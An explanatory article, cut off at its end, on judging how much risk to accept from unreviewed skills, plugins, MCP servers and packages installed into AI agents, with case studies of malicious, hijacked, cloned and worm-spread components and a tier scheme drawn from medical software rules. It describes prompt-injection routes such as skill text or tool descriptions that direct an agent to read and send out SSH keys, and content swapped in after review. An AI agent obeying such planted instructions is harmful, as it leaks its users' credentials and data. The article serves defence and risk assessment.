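# Deciding How Much Risk to Accept from Unreviewed Third-Party Components in AI Agents

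## What agents install, and what it means to accept the risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by reading files, running commands and calling other software. Users extend their agents with third-party components: packages, plugins, skills and tool servers. Almost anyone can publish a component, and most people install them from a registry, a public catalogue such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) or ClawHub (for the agent OpenClaw). Most components are unreviewed, meaning that no one accountable to the user has examined the current version. Someone still has to decide whether to run them, and that is a decision about risk in the ordinary sense used by engineers and insurers.

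### From registry to first run

Suppose a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on the user's own computer, wants it to manage a calendar and finds a suitable skill on ClawHub. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows; its main file is always SKILL.md. One command installs the skill, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills*. Outside code or text gains influence at seven moments, starting with the search and continuing for some time after the first useful answer.

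1. Browsing. The user picks by name, description, downloads and ratings. The author writes the name and the description, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a security analysis of the skill format, assume an attacker who can inflate the rest.
2. Installation. The command copies the folder into the agent's workspace. The skill may also name other software that it needs, which OpenClaw's macOS app can fetch through a package manager or from an address of the author's choosing. A checksum on that download is optional. One skill can therefore bring in the work of several further strangers.
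3. Setup. Many skills come with setup steps, as the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) observed. This one wants an API key for the calendar service. OpenClaw puts the key into the environment of its own process for the length of the agent's turn, where programs that the process starts can normally read it.
4. Session start. OpenClaw writes the descriptions of available skills into the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's first message. The author's words are now in front of the model, though nobody has mentioned a calendar.
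5. The first request. The user asks what is on for Thursday. The model compares the request with the description, judges the skill relevant and reads the whole of SKILL.md. An author who words the description broadly will see the skill load for much more than calendars.
6. Execution. The instructions direct the agent to run a bundled script. The script's source never enters the model's context, Li and colleagues point out; only its output comes back. That output includes event titles, so anyone who can send the user an invitation can now put text before the model too.
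7. Update. Some weeks later the user updates all installed skills at once. The agent picks up the new text on its next turn, on the strength of a decision that the user made about the old text.

Other products order these moments differently. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a skill file can contain shell commands that run before the model sees any of the text. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* presents this as a way to insert live data, such as the current state of a code repository. Claude Code checks each command against the user's permission rules, but the skill's own header can pre-approve the tools it wants, unless a rule of the user's says otherwise. A model wary enough to refuse a suspicious instruction would get no chance to refuse that one. (Claude Code does not run such commands on the user's machine in skills that it downloads from the user's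 Claude account.)

### Four kinds of component

| Component | What it is | How it reaches the agent | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Code that other programs call | npm or PyPI, often because the agent itself runs the install command while writing software | At installation if it has an install script, otherwise when a program loads it |
| Skill | Written instructions, sometimes with scripts | ClawHub, a Git repository, a copied folder, or inside a plugin | Its description at session start, the rest when the model or the user invokes it |
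| MCP server | A program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections | An entry in the agent's configuration, pointing to a local program or a remote address | Its tool descriptions on connection, its replies at every call |
| Plugin | A bundle that can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set events) | A plugin marketplace | As for its parts |

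One kind of component can contain others. A plugin can also install other plugins that it depends on. Anthropic notes that for some marketplaces the details pane doesn't list a plugin's parts before installation and shows only a notice that Claude Code will discover them during installation. The security company Pluto Security describes the result as a single opaque click that activates skills, servers, hooks and arbitrary binaries together. Skills can also be used in different products. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it.

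All four run by default with the agent's permissions, which are usually those of the person who started it. An operating system ties permissions to a user account, and a program that the agent starts runs under that account no matter who wrote it. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warns that plugins can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, specifies that this includes access to the terminal, local files and environment variables. A skill does not need to include a program, since the agent carries out the skill's instructions with tools it already has.

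An earlier mechanism, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 and 2024, had tighter limits. Plugins ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in a typed manifest, and had to go through review before publication. They were hard to write and few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Their successors gained flexibility by dropping most of those limits.

Two exceptions matter in practice. First, a remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine and can access only what the agent sends it, although its replies can also influence what the agent does. Second, some deployments put a boundary around the agent. For example, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local privileges under Claude Code's ordinary configuration. A component's reach is the data, credentials, systems and actions available to it once it runs, and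 it depends at least as much on where someone installs the component as on what the component contains.

### Why text can act like code

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a web form passes a name to a database through a parameterised query, the database receives the query and the name separately, so nothing a visitor types can become part of the command. Li and colleagues contrast this with agents, which lack that separation. The system prompt, the user's request, the skill's prose and the script's output all reach the model as text in one context, and the model has to infer from wording and position what to act on.

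Malicious instructions are harder to detect in a skill, because a skill is supposed to instruct the agent. A filter that looks for commands where there should be data won't catch them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenClaw's foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA, describes an installed skill as part of the agent's effective program. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) outlines an example attack in which a skill gives sound advice about a numerical library but also includes a "health check" to run before starting work. The check reads the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and sends it to an outside address.

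Tool descriptions can also act as instructions. An MCP server sends a plain-language description of each tool so that the model knows when to call it. If the description includes an instruction to first open a certain file and pass along its contents, some models will follow it. The tool's replies carry the same danger because an MCP response is, in Yang and colleagues' phrase, "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM".

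Attacks written as text instructions are less reliable than scripts, which run the same way every time. Models differ in how they treat hostile instructions, and Li and colleagues cite tests in which identical attacks through skills had different results on different models. But an attacker can put both text instructions and a script in one folder.

The same paper uses set notation to describe what the user gives away. Let *A* be every action available to the agent, such as file operations, network calls, and starting other programs. Let *D* be the actions that the skill declares. The user reads and approves *D*, but installing the skill grants all of *A*. Whoever controls the skill can therefore also use the actions in *A* that are outside *D*. For the calendar skill, *D* is reading and creating events. The actions outside *D* include reading SSH keys and rewriting the standing instruction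 files that shape the agent's later sessions, even those in which the calendar skill never loads.

The skill standard includes an optional header field, allowed-tools, but does not require products to enforce it. In Claude Code, the field turns off permission prompts for the tools it lists and leaves every other tool callable, although its name suggests that it restricts the skill to the listed tools. Anthropic limits the damage by ending this pre-approval when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation.

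### Three ways a component does harm

A malicious component does harm because its author built it to. Researchers reported 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026.

A hijacked component was legitimate until someone stole its maintainer's password or publishing key, or took over its repository. The attacker gains all of the component's existing installations and its good reputation. Kapner therefore treats installing a plugin as trusting the developer's whole release pipeline as well as the developer.

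A flawed component contains nothing malicious but has a weakness that a third party can exploit. Suppose the calendar script pastes event titles into a shell command without checking them. A stranger could then run a command by sending an invitation with that command as its title. The weakness can also be something other than a coding error. Koc and colleagues count a skill with benign content as a risk if it requires excessive authority, stores credentials carelessly or fails to disclose that it deletes things.

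An author can publish a clean skill, wait for it to gain users and then make it malicious. This case falls between malice and hijack. The author intends harm from the start, but at installation the skill looks exactly like an honest component that has not yet been hijacked.

The distinction matters when choosing safeguards. A background check on the author helps against malice but does nothing about a stolen password. Keeping a component at an old version protects against a later hijack, but any flaws in that version remain.

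### Accepting a risk, and failing to notice one

Risk equals likelihood times impact, where likelihood is the chance that the component causes harm over some period and impact is the size of that harm. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. Risk tolerance is a limit, set in advance, above which residual risk may not be accepted. Risk acceptance is an authorized person's decision to proceed with a stated residual risk.

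An example with invented numbers shows how the terms fit together. Suppose the calendar skill has a 1 in 500 chance of turning harmful within a year, wherever it is installed. On a spare laptop that holds little besides the calendar, the loss might be $1,000, so the inherent risk is 0.002 × $1,000, or $2 a year. On a machine that holds the keys for publishing a company's software, the loss might be $5 million, so the inherent risk is $10,000 a year. If the company confines the skill so it cannot reach the publishing keys, and the worst loss falls to $50,000, the residual risk is $100 a year. With a tolerance of $500 per component, the unconfined installation exceeds the limit, but an authorised manager may accept the confined one.

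Nobody knows these inputs so exactly. Multiplying them also treats a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster as equal whenever the results match, which few organisations would accept. The later steps of the decision refine both inputs and handle cases where a single average is misleading.

The usual responses to a risk are to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it. The user can avoid it by doing without the skill or by writing the twenty lines of script that the task needs. They can reduce it by reading the code, pinning the version or limiting what the skill can access. They can transfer it by buying insurance or a supported product whose vendor takes on liability by contract. The common open-source licences disclaim liability, so using a free component does not in itself transfer any risk, and no contract can make leaked data secret again. Accepting the risk means going ahead knowingly. Most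 sound decisions combine these responses, reducing what is easy to reduce and accepting the rest.

People accept risk in this sense less often than they install components. By Kapner's account, most developers install plugins without reading any of the source. They bear the risk but have not accepted it, because they never considered the residual risk. The same is true of the user who approved *D* and granted *A*, with regard to everything in between, and of the team whose plugin brought in a dependency that nobody noticed. An agent can also add a package mid-task with no person present, and Anthropic now starts Claude Code's terminal sessions by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. A person can accept the risk of such installations only beforehand, by setting a rule about what the agent may add.

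A related mistake is to treat someone else's check as a review. Anthropic reviews MCP connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server. ClawHub scans skills automatically, but between February and May 2026, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, found five malicious skills there that the scans had not blocked. A clean scan is evidence about how likely a component is to cause harm, and a decision may rest partly on it. But the component remains unreviewed until an accountable person has examined the version that will run, and any new version starts out unreviewed.

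Whoever is deciding should first consider the worst a compromised component could do in the application, and then how likely this component is to be harmful. The next step is to apply safeguards: checking where the component came from, controlling which version runs and when it changes, and limiting what it can access and do. The decision-maker then compares the remaining risk with the risk tolerance. Someone with the authority to accept that risk either accepts or refuses it, and is accountable for the decision.

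## How unreviewed components have caused harm

Publicly documented attacks through agent components go back little more than a year. In September 2025 the security company Koi exposed an email tool that it called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. By October 2026 researchers had also documented poisoned skills, hijacked plugins and worms that rewrite the settings of coding agents.

News reports of these attacks often confuse three quantities: exposure (how many people could have received the component), installation (how many machines ran it), and proven loss (what someone has confirmed as stolen or damaged). Most published figures measure exposure, and download counts overstate installation because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. The reports rarely include proven losses. Victims rarely learn which program stole a password, so the lack of proven losses doesn't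 mean that losses were small.

### Malicious from the start: ClawHavoc

On 27 January 2026, an account named aslaep123 published a trading-bot skill on ClawHub. It is the first malicious skill in the timeline in *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by Antiy CERT, a Chinese antivirus company's emergency response team. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. According to a security advisory posted on GitHub on 3 February, OpenClaw's community had removed the skills by hand.

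The skills were presented as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube summarisers, Google Workspace connectors and automatic updaters. Most contained no malware, but their documentation listed a "prerequisite", and users who followed the instructions downloaded and ran a program from somewhere else. The Windows program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. The macOS program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Many of OpenClaw's users are engineers who would be wary of an email attachment, but Antiy CERT argues that they are used to installing helper tools to get AI software working.

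Six of the skills in Koi's first count worked differently. Two provided what appeared to be a working search tool for a prediction market, but an ordinary search opened a backdoor placed about 180 lines into the code. Another was presented as a weather assistant but sent out the file where OpenClaw stored its keys for paid AI services.

Published counts of malicious skills measure different things. They range from 341 to 1,184, but *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a parallel study from the security company Snyk, counted only 76.

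| Count | Source | As of | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| 76 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | Skills that staff had confirmed by hand, from 3,984 scanned |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical store, removed ones included |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found by the time ClawHub had passed 10,700 |

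Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 packages, the largest number, is older than the 824. The difference isn't evidence of a decline, because Antiy CERT examined everything that had ever been on ClawHub, while Koi's first audit covered only what was available at the time. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, so the total is a poor measure of how varied the threats were. The Snyk team didn't have time to check every skill its scanner flagged, and it presents its count of 76 as an undercount.

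None of these figures is a count of victims. The closest figure to a measure of exposure is the 14,285 total downloads of 60 packages from one uploader that were still on ClawHub on 5 February. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that uploaders can inflate download counts, so this total may overstate exposure. Neither Koi nor Antiy CERT reports a number of infected machines or a confirmed theft.

Reading the setup steps would have stopped most of this campaign, because the request to run a stranger's program was visible there. A sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes that a component can use, would have given limited protection, because a command that users paste into their own terminal runs outside any boundary around the agent. A sandbox that denied access to the key file or blocked the outgoing connection would have worked well against the weather skill.

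A cooldown, a deliberate wait between a version's publication and its installation, would have protected most users too, because Koi exposed the mass upload within about a day. But waiting only helps if someone acts on the warning before the wait ends. ClawHub still offered a skill called base-agent on 5 February, although it had been uploaded on 28 January and was on Koi's list of malicious skills.

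### Trusted, then turned: postmark-mcp and MemOS

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. The npm package postmark-mcp let an agent send mail through it, and Koi reports that the first fifteen versions did nothing else. Version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. It added a single line of code, which blind-copied the developer on every email the agent sent.

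Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. The company published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, although its article describes mail leaking for months (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*). A public database of malicious packages added an entry on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

The exposure figures are also uncertain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It called this a "guestimate". ThaiCERT reports a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. If both download figures are right, nearly all of the downloads happened within about a week, and the package was probably much newer than the long-trusted tool Koi describes.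 Neither Koi nor ThaiCERT reports a confirmed loss. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove existing installations, which kept copying emails.

Pinning, which fixes a component to one exact version or content hash, would have kept anyone who had approved version 1.0.15 on clean code. Checking the vendor's documentation would have helped more, because Postmark says it had published no MCP server on npm before the incident, so the package was an impersonation from its first version. Network limits would have helped little, because the tool needed a connection to Postmark to work and the stolen copies went out as part of the same messages.

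An attacker can also publish malicious versions of a component whose owner is honest. MemOS is open-source software that gives agents a memory between sessions, and its maker, MemTensor, publishes a plugin that connects OpenClaw to it. On 23 September 2026 an attacker released malicious versions of this plugin on npm and of the related MemoryOS package on PyPI, all under MemTensor's name. According to an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reported in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the attacker pushed changes to MemTensor's repositories that made the company's release pipeline leak its publishing tokens.

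The plugin launched a credential stealer called sckit when the agent's gateway started and again each time the agent recalled a memory. On each recall, it also sent what the user had just typed to the malware. A memory plugin has to see prompts and run all day to work, so its ordinary permissions were enough for the theft. The stealer searched for keys to cloud services, code repositories and package registries. Blocking install scripts, a common precaution with npm, would not have stopped the malware because it started during normal use instead of at installation.

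Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. The Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) suggests that the attacker was testing the payload between normal releases. A team that examined 0.1.24 and found nothing malicious therefore could not assume that 0.1.25 was safe.

Attackers uploaded malicious versions of MemTensor packages to npm and PyPI between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. Zanki (2026) published a warning, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, at 09:16, less than seven hours after the first upload. PyPI quarantined its package, but npm was still offering the malicious versions when The Hacker News covered the attack that day. MemOS had about 11,500 GitHub stars, but stars are bookmarks and don't show how many machines ran the malicious versions. The malware,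 sckit, contained code for spreading itself to other packages, though 林 reported three days later that nobody had yet seen it spread this way.

A one-day cooldown before installing new versions would have lasted until after the malicious uploads had ended and the first warnings had appeared. However, anyone who waited a day and then installed the newest version without checking for alerts could still have downloaded malware from npm. For those who installed the malware immediately, keeping valuable credentials out of the agent's process would have limited the theft.

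### Copied or taken over

In August 2026 the security firm Zenity described an attack campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and at first left the content harmless. Once a clone had gained installations, they added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, bundle them with details of the machine and send them off.

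One family of these skills accumulated more than 1.7 million installs in total, but one user can account for many installs, and Zenity could not say how many people fell victim. It also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes someone was holding for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand.

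The install count was part of the deception. In February, the scanner that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ran had raised no critical alarm on any of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. They thought this was consistent with popularity filtering out bad skills, but advised against treating popularity as proof of safety. The clones support this advice because they became popular before they became dangerous. Users who followed a link from the original author's page instead of searching the registry would have avoided the clones, and pinning would have kept existing users on the harmless text.

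An attacker can sometimes take over the original skill as well. Many skills are folders in a Git repository, and installed copies get their updates from that repository. If the owner abandons the account or web address a skill depends on, a stranger may be able to claim it and then control what existing users receive under a name they already trust. A background check on the author doesn't protect against this or against a stolen password. A pinned copy of the skill's files is safe from later replacement, unless the skill fetches something from the abandoned address when it runs.

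### Changed after approval: AIR's demonstration

On 22 June 2026, the security firm AIR published an experiment on content fetched at run time. AIR built a skill for designing landing pages, placed it in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every skill scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe.

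The skill contained nothing malicious when it was checked. It referred the agent to documentation on an outside website, as many honest skills do, and AIR controlled that website. After the skill passed its checks, AIR changed the site's content, and agents that consulted it received new instructions. The skill file did not change. A reviewer who read all of it would have seen only part of what the agent later followed, because the rest did not yet exist.

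AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside AIR has reproduced that figure. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) separated AIR's claims from what could be checked independently, and found the request to add the skill, the review and the file itself on GitHub. The file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR's disclosure. The demonstration did no damage by design and collected only each user's email address, so the proven loss is close to nil. It is good evidence that the method works, but it gives little indication of how many users a real attacker would reach.

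The gap was known before AIR exploited it. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described skills that load instructions from an address the skill's author controls. They gave a live example from Moltbook, a website for AI agents, whose skill told agents to check the site every few hours and replace their skill files whenever a new version appeared. They judged that Moltbook's operator could have hijacked all 1.5 million of its users this way. They recommended that skill authors make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace.

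Pinning and repeated scans both fail against this route because the skill file, and therefore its hash, never changes. A list of the only addresses from which an agent may take instructions or install software would have helped, provided that whoever wrote it had checked that each address belonged to the product it named. A reader could have caught the substitution by comparing the documentation link with Google's real site for Stitch, the design tool that the skill claimed to use. Hoppe thinks few people would know the right address by heart.

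### Self-spreading: from Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

A worm in a package often runs from an install script and searches the victim's machine for credentials. If it finds a token for publishing to a registry, it adds itself to the packages the victim maintains and releases new versions of them. Everyone who updates one of those packages is then exposed, including other maintainers, so the worm can keep spreading without the attacker choosing the next target.

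The worms of 2026 descend from Shai-Hulud, a 2025 npm campaign. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses a February attack that shared many of Shai-Hulud's functions. It used names close to those of popular packages such as claude-code and poisoned the AI tools on a victim's machine. From March, a criminal group called TeamPCP carried out the series of attacks that Datadog Security Labs traces. In May the group hit TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript packages (Kurmi, 2026, *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*).

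That same month, people claiming to belong to the group released the worm's source code and invited others to modify it. Variants and copycats followed, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The security company GitGuardian describes other malware from the same period: two worms on npm in early June, one of them planted in 36 packages, and four more attacks on npm and PyPI by mid-July.

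ChainDrop, the largest of the variants described here, began on 4 August 2026. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* describes how an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of Keyv, a library for storing temporary data, and put the worm into Keyv and eight related packages. Within the day, the worm had spread to packages from several other organisations.

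Estimates of how many package versions the Keyv-linked npm worm poisoned vary by a factor of about four. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that SafeDep verified 353 poisoned versions under 79 package names in the registry, and that SafeDep's monitoring suggested a wider footprint of 442 versions under 353 names. It also gives Aikido's later total of at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions. Nobody could reproduce either of the broader totals from a complete public list at the time, so the verified 353 versions are the safest lower bound.

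The affected packages together have 2 billion downloads a month. This number is nearly useless as a measure of harm because it reflects the packages' normal popularity across all versions and doesn't show how many machines fetched a poisoned version while it was available.

The worm reached software for building AI applications through the npm package tensorlake, a development kit for Tensorlake's cloud services and sandboxes. On 7 October 2026, at 01:20 UTC, someone committed malicious files to the project's repository under a maintainer's name. The files were visible there for about a day before the project's own release process published them as version 0.5.144. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) appeared at 02:54 UTC on 8 October. npm had stopped offering the version by the time the press covered it that day, so the public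 exposure was short.

The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the package stole configuration and MCP files belonging to Claude, Cursor, Windsurf and other AI tools, as well as the usual tokens and keys. Such files list the services an agent can use and may contain the keys to them. The article does not say how many people installed the package.

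The worm also wrote settings files for Claude Code and the editor VS Code into every code repository it could reach, so it would run again when someone opened the project in either program. ChainDrop had already planted similar hooks in August. Uninstalling tensorlake leaves the settings files behind. If a victim shares the altered repository, a colleague who never installed the package can run the worm by opening the project.

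Cleaning up after the worm was also risky. One of its components kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the component ran more code from the attacker, probably to destroy data. Victims would normally revoke stolen tokens first, but in this case it was safer to isolate the infected machine before revoking them.

A cooldown of a few days would have kept out these poisoned releases, since warnings appeared within hours. Blocking install scripts would have stopped the code that launched both Keyv's worm and Tensorlake's, but the MemOS attack shows that an attacker can easily do without an install script. Provenance, which is evidence of who built a component, from which source and by which process, would have been a poor guide because Tensorlake's real release process built the malicious version. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen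 Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another infected release with valid provenance. Keeping publishing tokens off machines where agents install packages would have removed a way for the worm to spread from those machines, but it would not have protected the machines themselves.

### Wrong name

Attackers can also exploit typing mistakes. Koi's first list includes 29 skills with names, such as clawhubb and cllawhub, that a hurried user might type instead of the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Unlike in the other routes, the user then gets a component they neither asked for nor chose.

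A model can make such mistakes without mistyping anything. When it writes code or sets up a tool, it may invent a plausible package name. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one and wait for a model to use it. The attacker doesn't have to trick the user, who may never see the name if the agent runs the installation itself.

A case from June 2026 falls between a mistyped package name and an invented one. The official MCP server for PostgreSQL has a scoped name on npm, meaning one with a prefix under which only its owner can publish. Someone registered the same name without the prefix, mcp-server-postgres. A person or a model might drop the prefix when writing the name from memory. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that the package ran a script on every installation and sent out data that included the machine's name. The entry doesn't establish that any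 model suggested the name, or that the package caused a loss.

How often models invent package names depends on the model and on whether the agent can look names up, so a current risk estimate should not use a rate measured on older models without that ability. An agent that checks whether a package exists will reject an invented name only until an attacker registers it. A list of approved packages with their exact names, copied from the vendor's documentation, avoids this problem. Requiring packages to be a minimum age also helps, though less against names that someone registered long ago and held in reserve.

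### Routes and safeguards

| Route | Cases | Safeguard most likely to have helped | Little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | ClawHavoc | Reading the setup steps and refusing outside downloads | Pinning the malicious version |
| Trusted, then turned | postmark-mcp, MemOS | Pinning, plus a cooldown for new versions | A clean record in earlier versions |
| Copied or taken over | Cloned skills on skills.sh | Following the original author's own link, then pinning | Install counts |
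| Changed after approval | AIR's demonstration | Limits on where the agent may fetch instructions and software | Pinning or rescanning the skill file |
| Self-spreading | Shai-Hulud, ChainDrop, Tensorlake | A cooldown, with publishing tokens kept elsewhere | Valid provenance |
| Wrong name | mcp-server-postgres, ClawHub look-alikes | A list of approved packages with exact names | Checking that the name exists |

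## Sorting applications by what is at stake

The credential stealer in the MemTensor plugin could have taken credentials for a company's cloud from a release engineer's laptop, but it would have found nothing valuable on an empty test machine. A decision about a component therefore starts with what the agent does, where it runs and what it can reach there. These factors determine the application's stakes tier, a class of application defined by the worst harm a compromised component could do in it.

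It helps to set the tier before looking at any component, because someone who has already found a popular skill that does the job has a motive to decide that little could go wrong. The same tier applies to every later component in the application until the agent's reach changes. Whoever sets it should assume that the component is hostile, and leave the likelihood of that for the next step of the decision.

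The worst harm considered for an application must be credible, because it is possible to imagine a disaster following from any compromised laptop. A harm is credible if an attacker could cause it using the agent's current access, and any further access that opens up, without relying on several unrelated pieces of luck. The component's advertised function doesn't show what harm it could do. The fake weather assistant on ClawHub stole keys to paid AI services, which are unrelated to forecasting the weather.

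### Five questions about reach

1. Which secrets and personal data can the component reach? People tend to list what the agent uses. The better list is everything that the agent's user account can read, which on an ordinary computer includes SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser sessions, the configuration files of other AI tools and years of email. Much of that email is other people's personal data.
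2. Which actions can it take? It might be able to send messages in the user's name, push code, issue refunds, change records or rewrite the agent's own standing instructions. A permission that nobody uses still counts in full. In 2026 several governments' cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, and Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that it names both over-privileged agents and insecure third-party tools as things that make a compromise likelier and more damaging.
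3. Which of those actions can nobody undo? A deleted file comes back from a backup, provided the component couldn't delete the backup too. A payment to a thief usually doesn't come back, and neither does a leaked medical record. Changing a stolen password stops further use of it but recovers nothing that the thief has already copied. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and their examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. An outgoing connection may look like an odd companion to the other two, but data that has left the machine is gone for good.
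4. Who besides the installer would be hurt? People may gamble with their own holiday photos. They have no such freedom with their correspondents' letters, their customers' card numbers or the computers of everyone who installs their software, and harm to others may also bring legal duties.
5. How quickly would anyone notice? Many losses grow by the day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compromised component diverts $400 a day from a shop's refund system. If someone checks refunds every evening, the shop loses $400. If it reconciles its accounts once a quarter, it loses about $36,000. Theft of data is worse in this respect, because a copied email leaves the original where it was and nobody misses it.

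The order matters because nobody can answer the last three questions without the lists that the first two produce.

### Four tiers

No standard defines tiers for agent components. The four proposed here are adapted from older schemes in medicine, government and heavy industry. An application belongs in the highest tier whose test it meets, with tier 4 the highest.

| Tier | Membership test | Examples |
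|---|---|---|
| 4. Critical | A compromised component could contribute to death or serious injury, stop an essential service, or move or destroy a sum that the organisation or its customers could not absorb | Agents that change treatment schedules, operate industrial equipment or release large payments |
| 3. Shared | It could expose many other people's data, alter systems or software that others rely on, or cost an organisation significant money | A workstation with the right to publish software; a customer-support agent |
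| 2. Personal | It could expose or destroy something real, but the harm would fall mainly on the installer, who could recover | A home assistant with one person's calendar |
| 1. Disposable | The owner could wipe the machine and cancel every credential on it today, and nobody would lose anything they would miss | A throwaway virtual machine with made-up data and no logins that work elsewhere |

The money thresholds depend on who would bear the loss. A sum that a manufacturer would write off could close a family business, so each organisation should set its own thresholds in advance, separately from the numerical limits on acceptable risk that it sets later.

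Developers often call an agent a test when it runs on a copy of the production database or under their everyday GitHub login, but neither is disposable, so the agent doesn't belong in Tier 1. If two people disagree about a tier, the higher one should apply until someone shows that the agent can't cause the worse harm.

### Medical software: assume that it fails

Makers of medical devices have sorted software by its worst consequence since 2006, under a standard called IEC 62304. The current rules are in IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. The manufacturer puts each software system in one of three classes:

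- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk stays acceptable because of controls outside the software.
- Class B: even with those outside controls, the software can contribute to an unacceptable risk, and the possible harm is an injury that is not serious.
- Class C: the same, but the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The standard also tells manufacturers to assume a probability of 1 that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, notes that they tend to overlook the accompanying explanation that this assumption serves only to determine the class and doesn't mean the software will certainly fail. Assuming that a component is hostile likewise determines the application's tier without estimating how likely the component is to be hostile.

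A manufacturer can lower the class by adding controls outside the software, and IEC gives hardware, an independent software system and health care procedures as examples. An agent's owner can lower an application's tier in the same way. For example, a payment limit that the bank enforces can bring one down from tier 4. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to pay more than $100 cannot lower the tier, because a malicious component can add its own text to the same model's input. If the bank's limit has already lowered the tier, including it when working out how much the safeguards reduce the risk would count it twice.

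IEC 62304 calls third-party code SOUP, or software of unknown provenance. The term covers generally available software not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. Almost everything an agent installs would qualify. The standard permits SOUP, but the manufacturer must record each item's title, maker and exact version. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also specify what the device needs from the item and review the item's published list of known faults.

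Software of unknown origin is not held to looser requirements. When a manufacturer applies the standard to a group of software items, every item takes the strictest class in the group unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a lower one. For class C, the manufacturer must also identify any separation between items that the safety argument depends on and state how it will make that separation effective. IEC's example is running the items on different processors with no shared resources. A manufacturer also cannot declare its whole software system to be SOUP to avoid responsibility for it.

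Most of this suits agents well, except the list of known faults. That list contains mistakes that somebody has found and reported, so it can miss a backdoor, which an attacker would not report.

### Federal systems: the high-water mark

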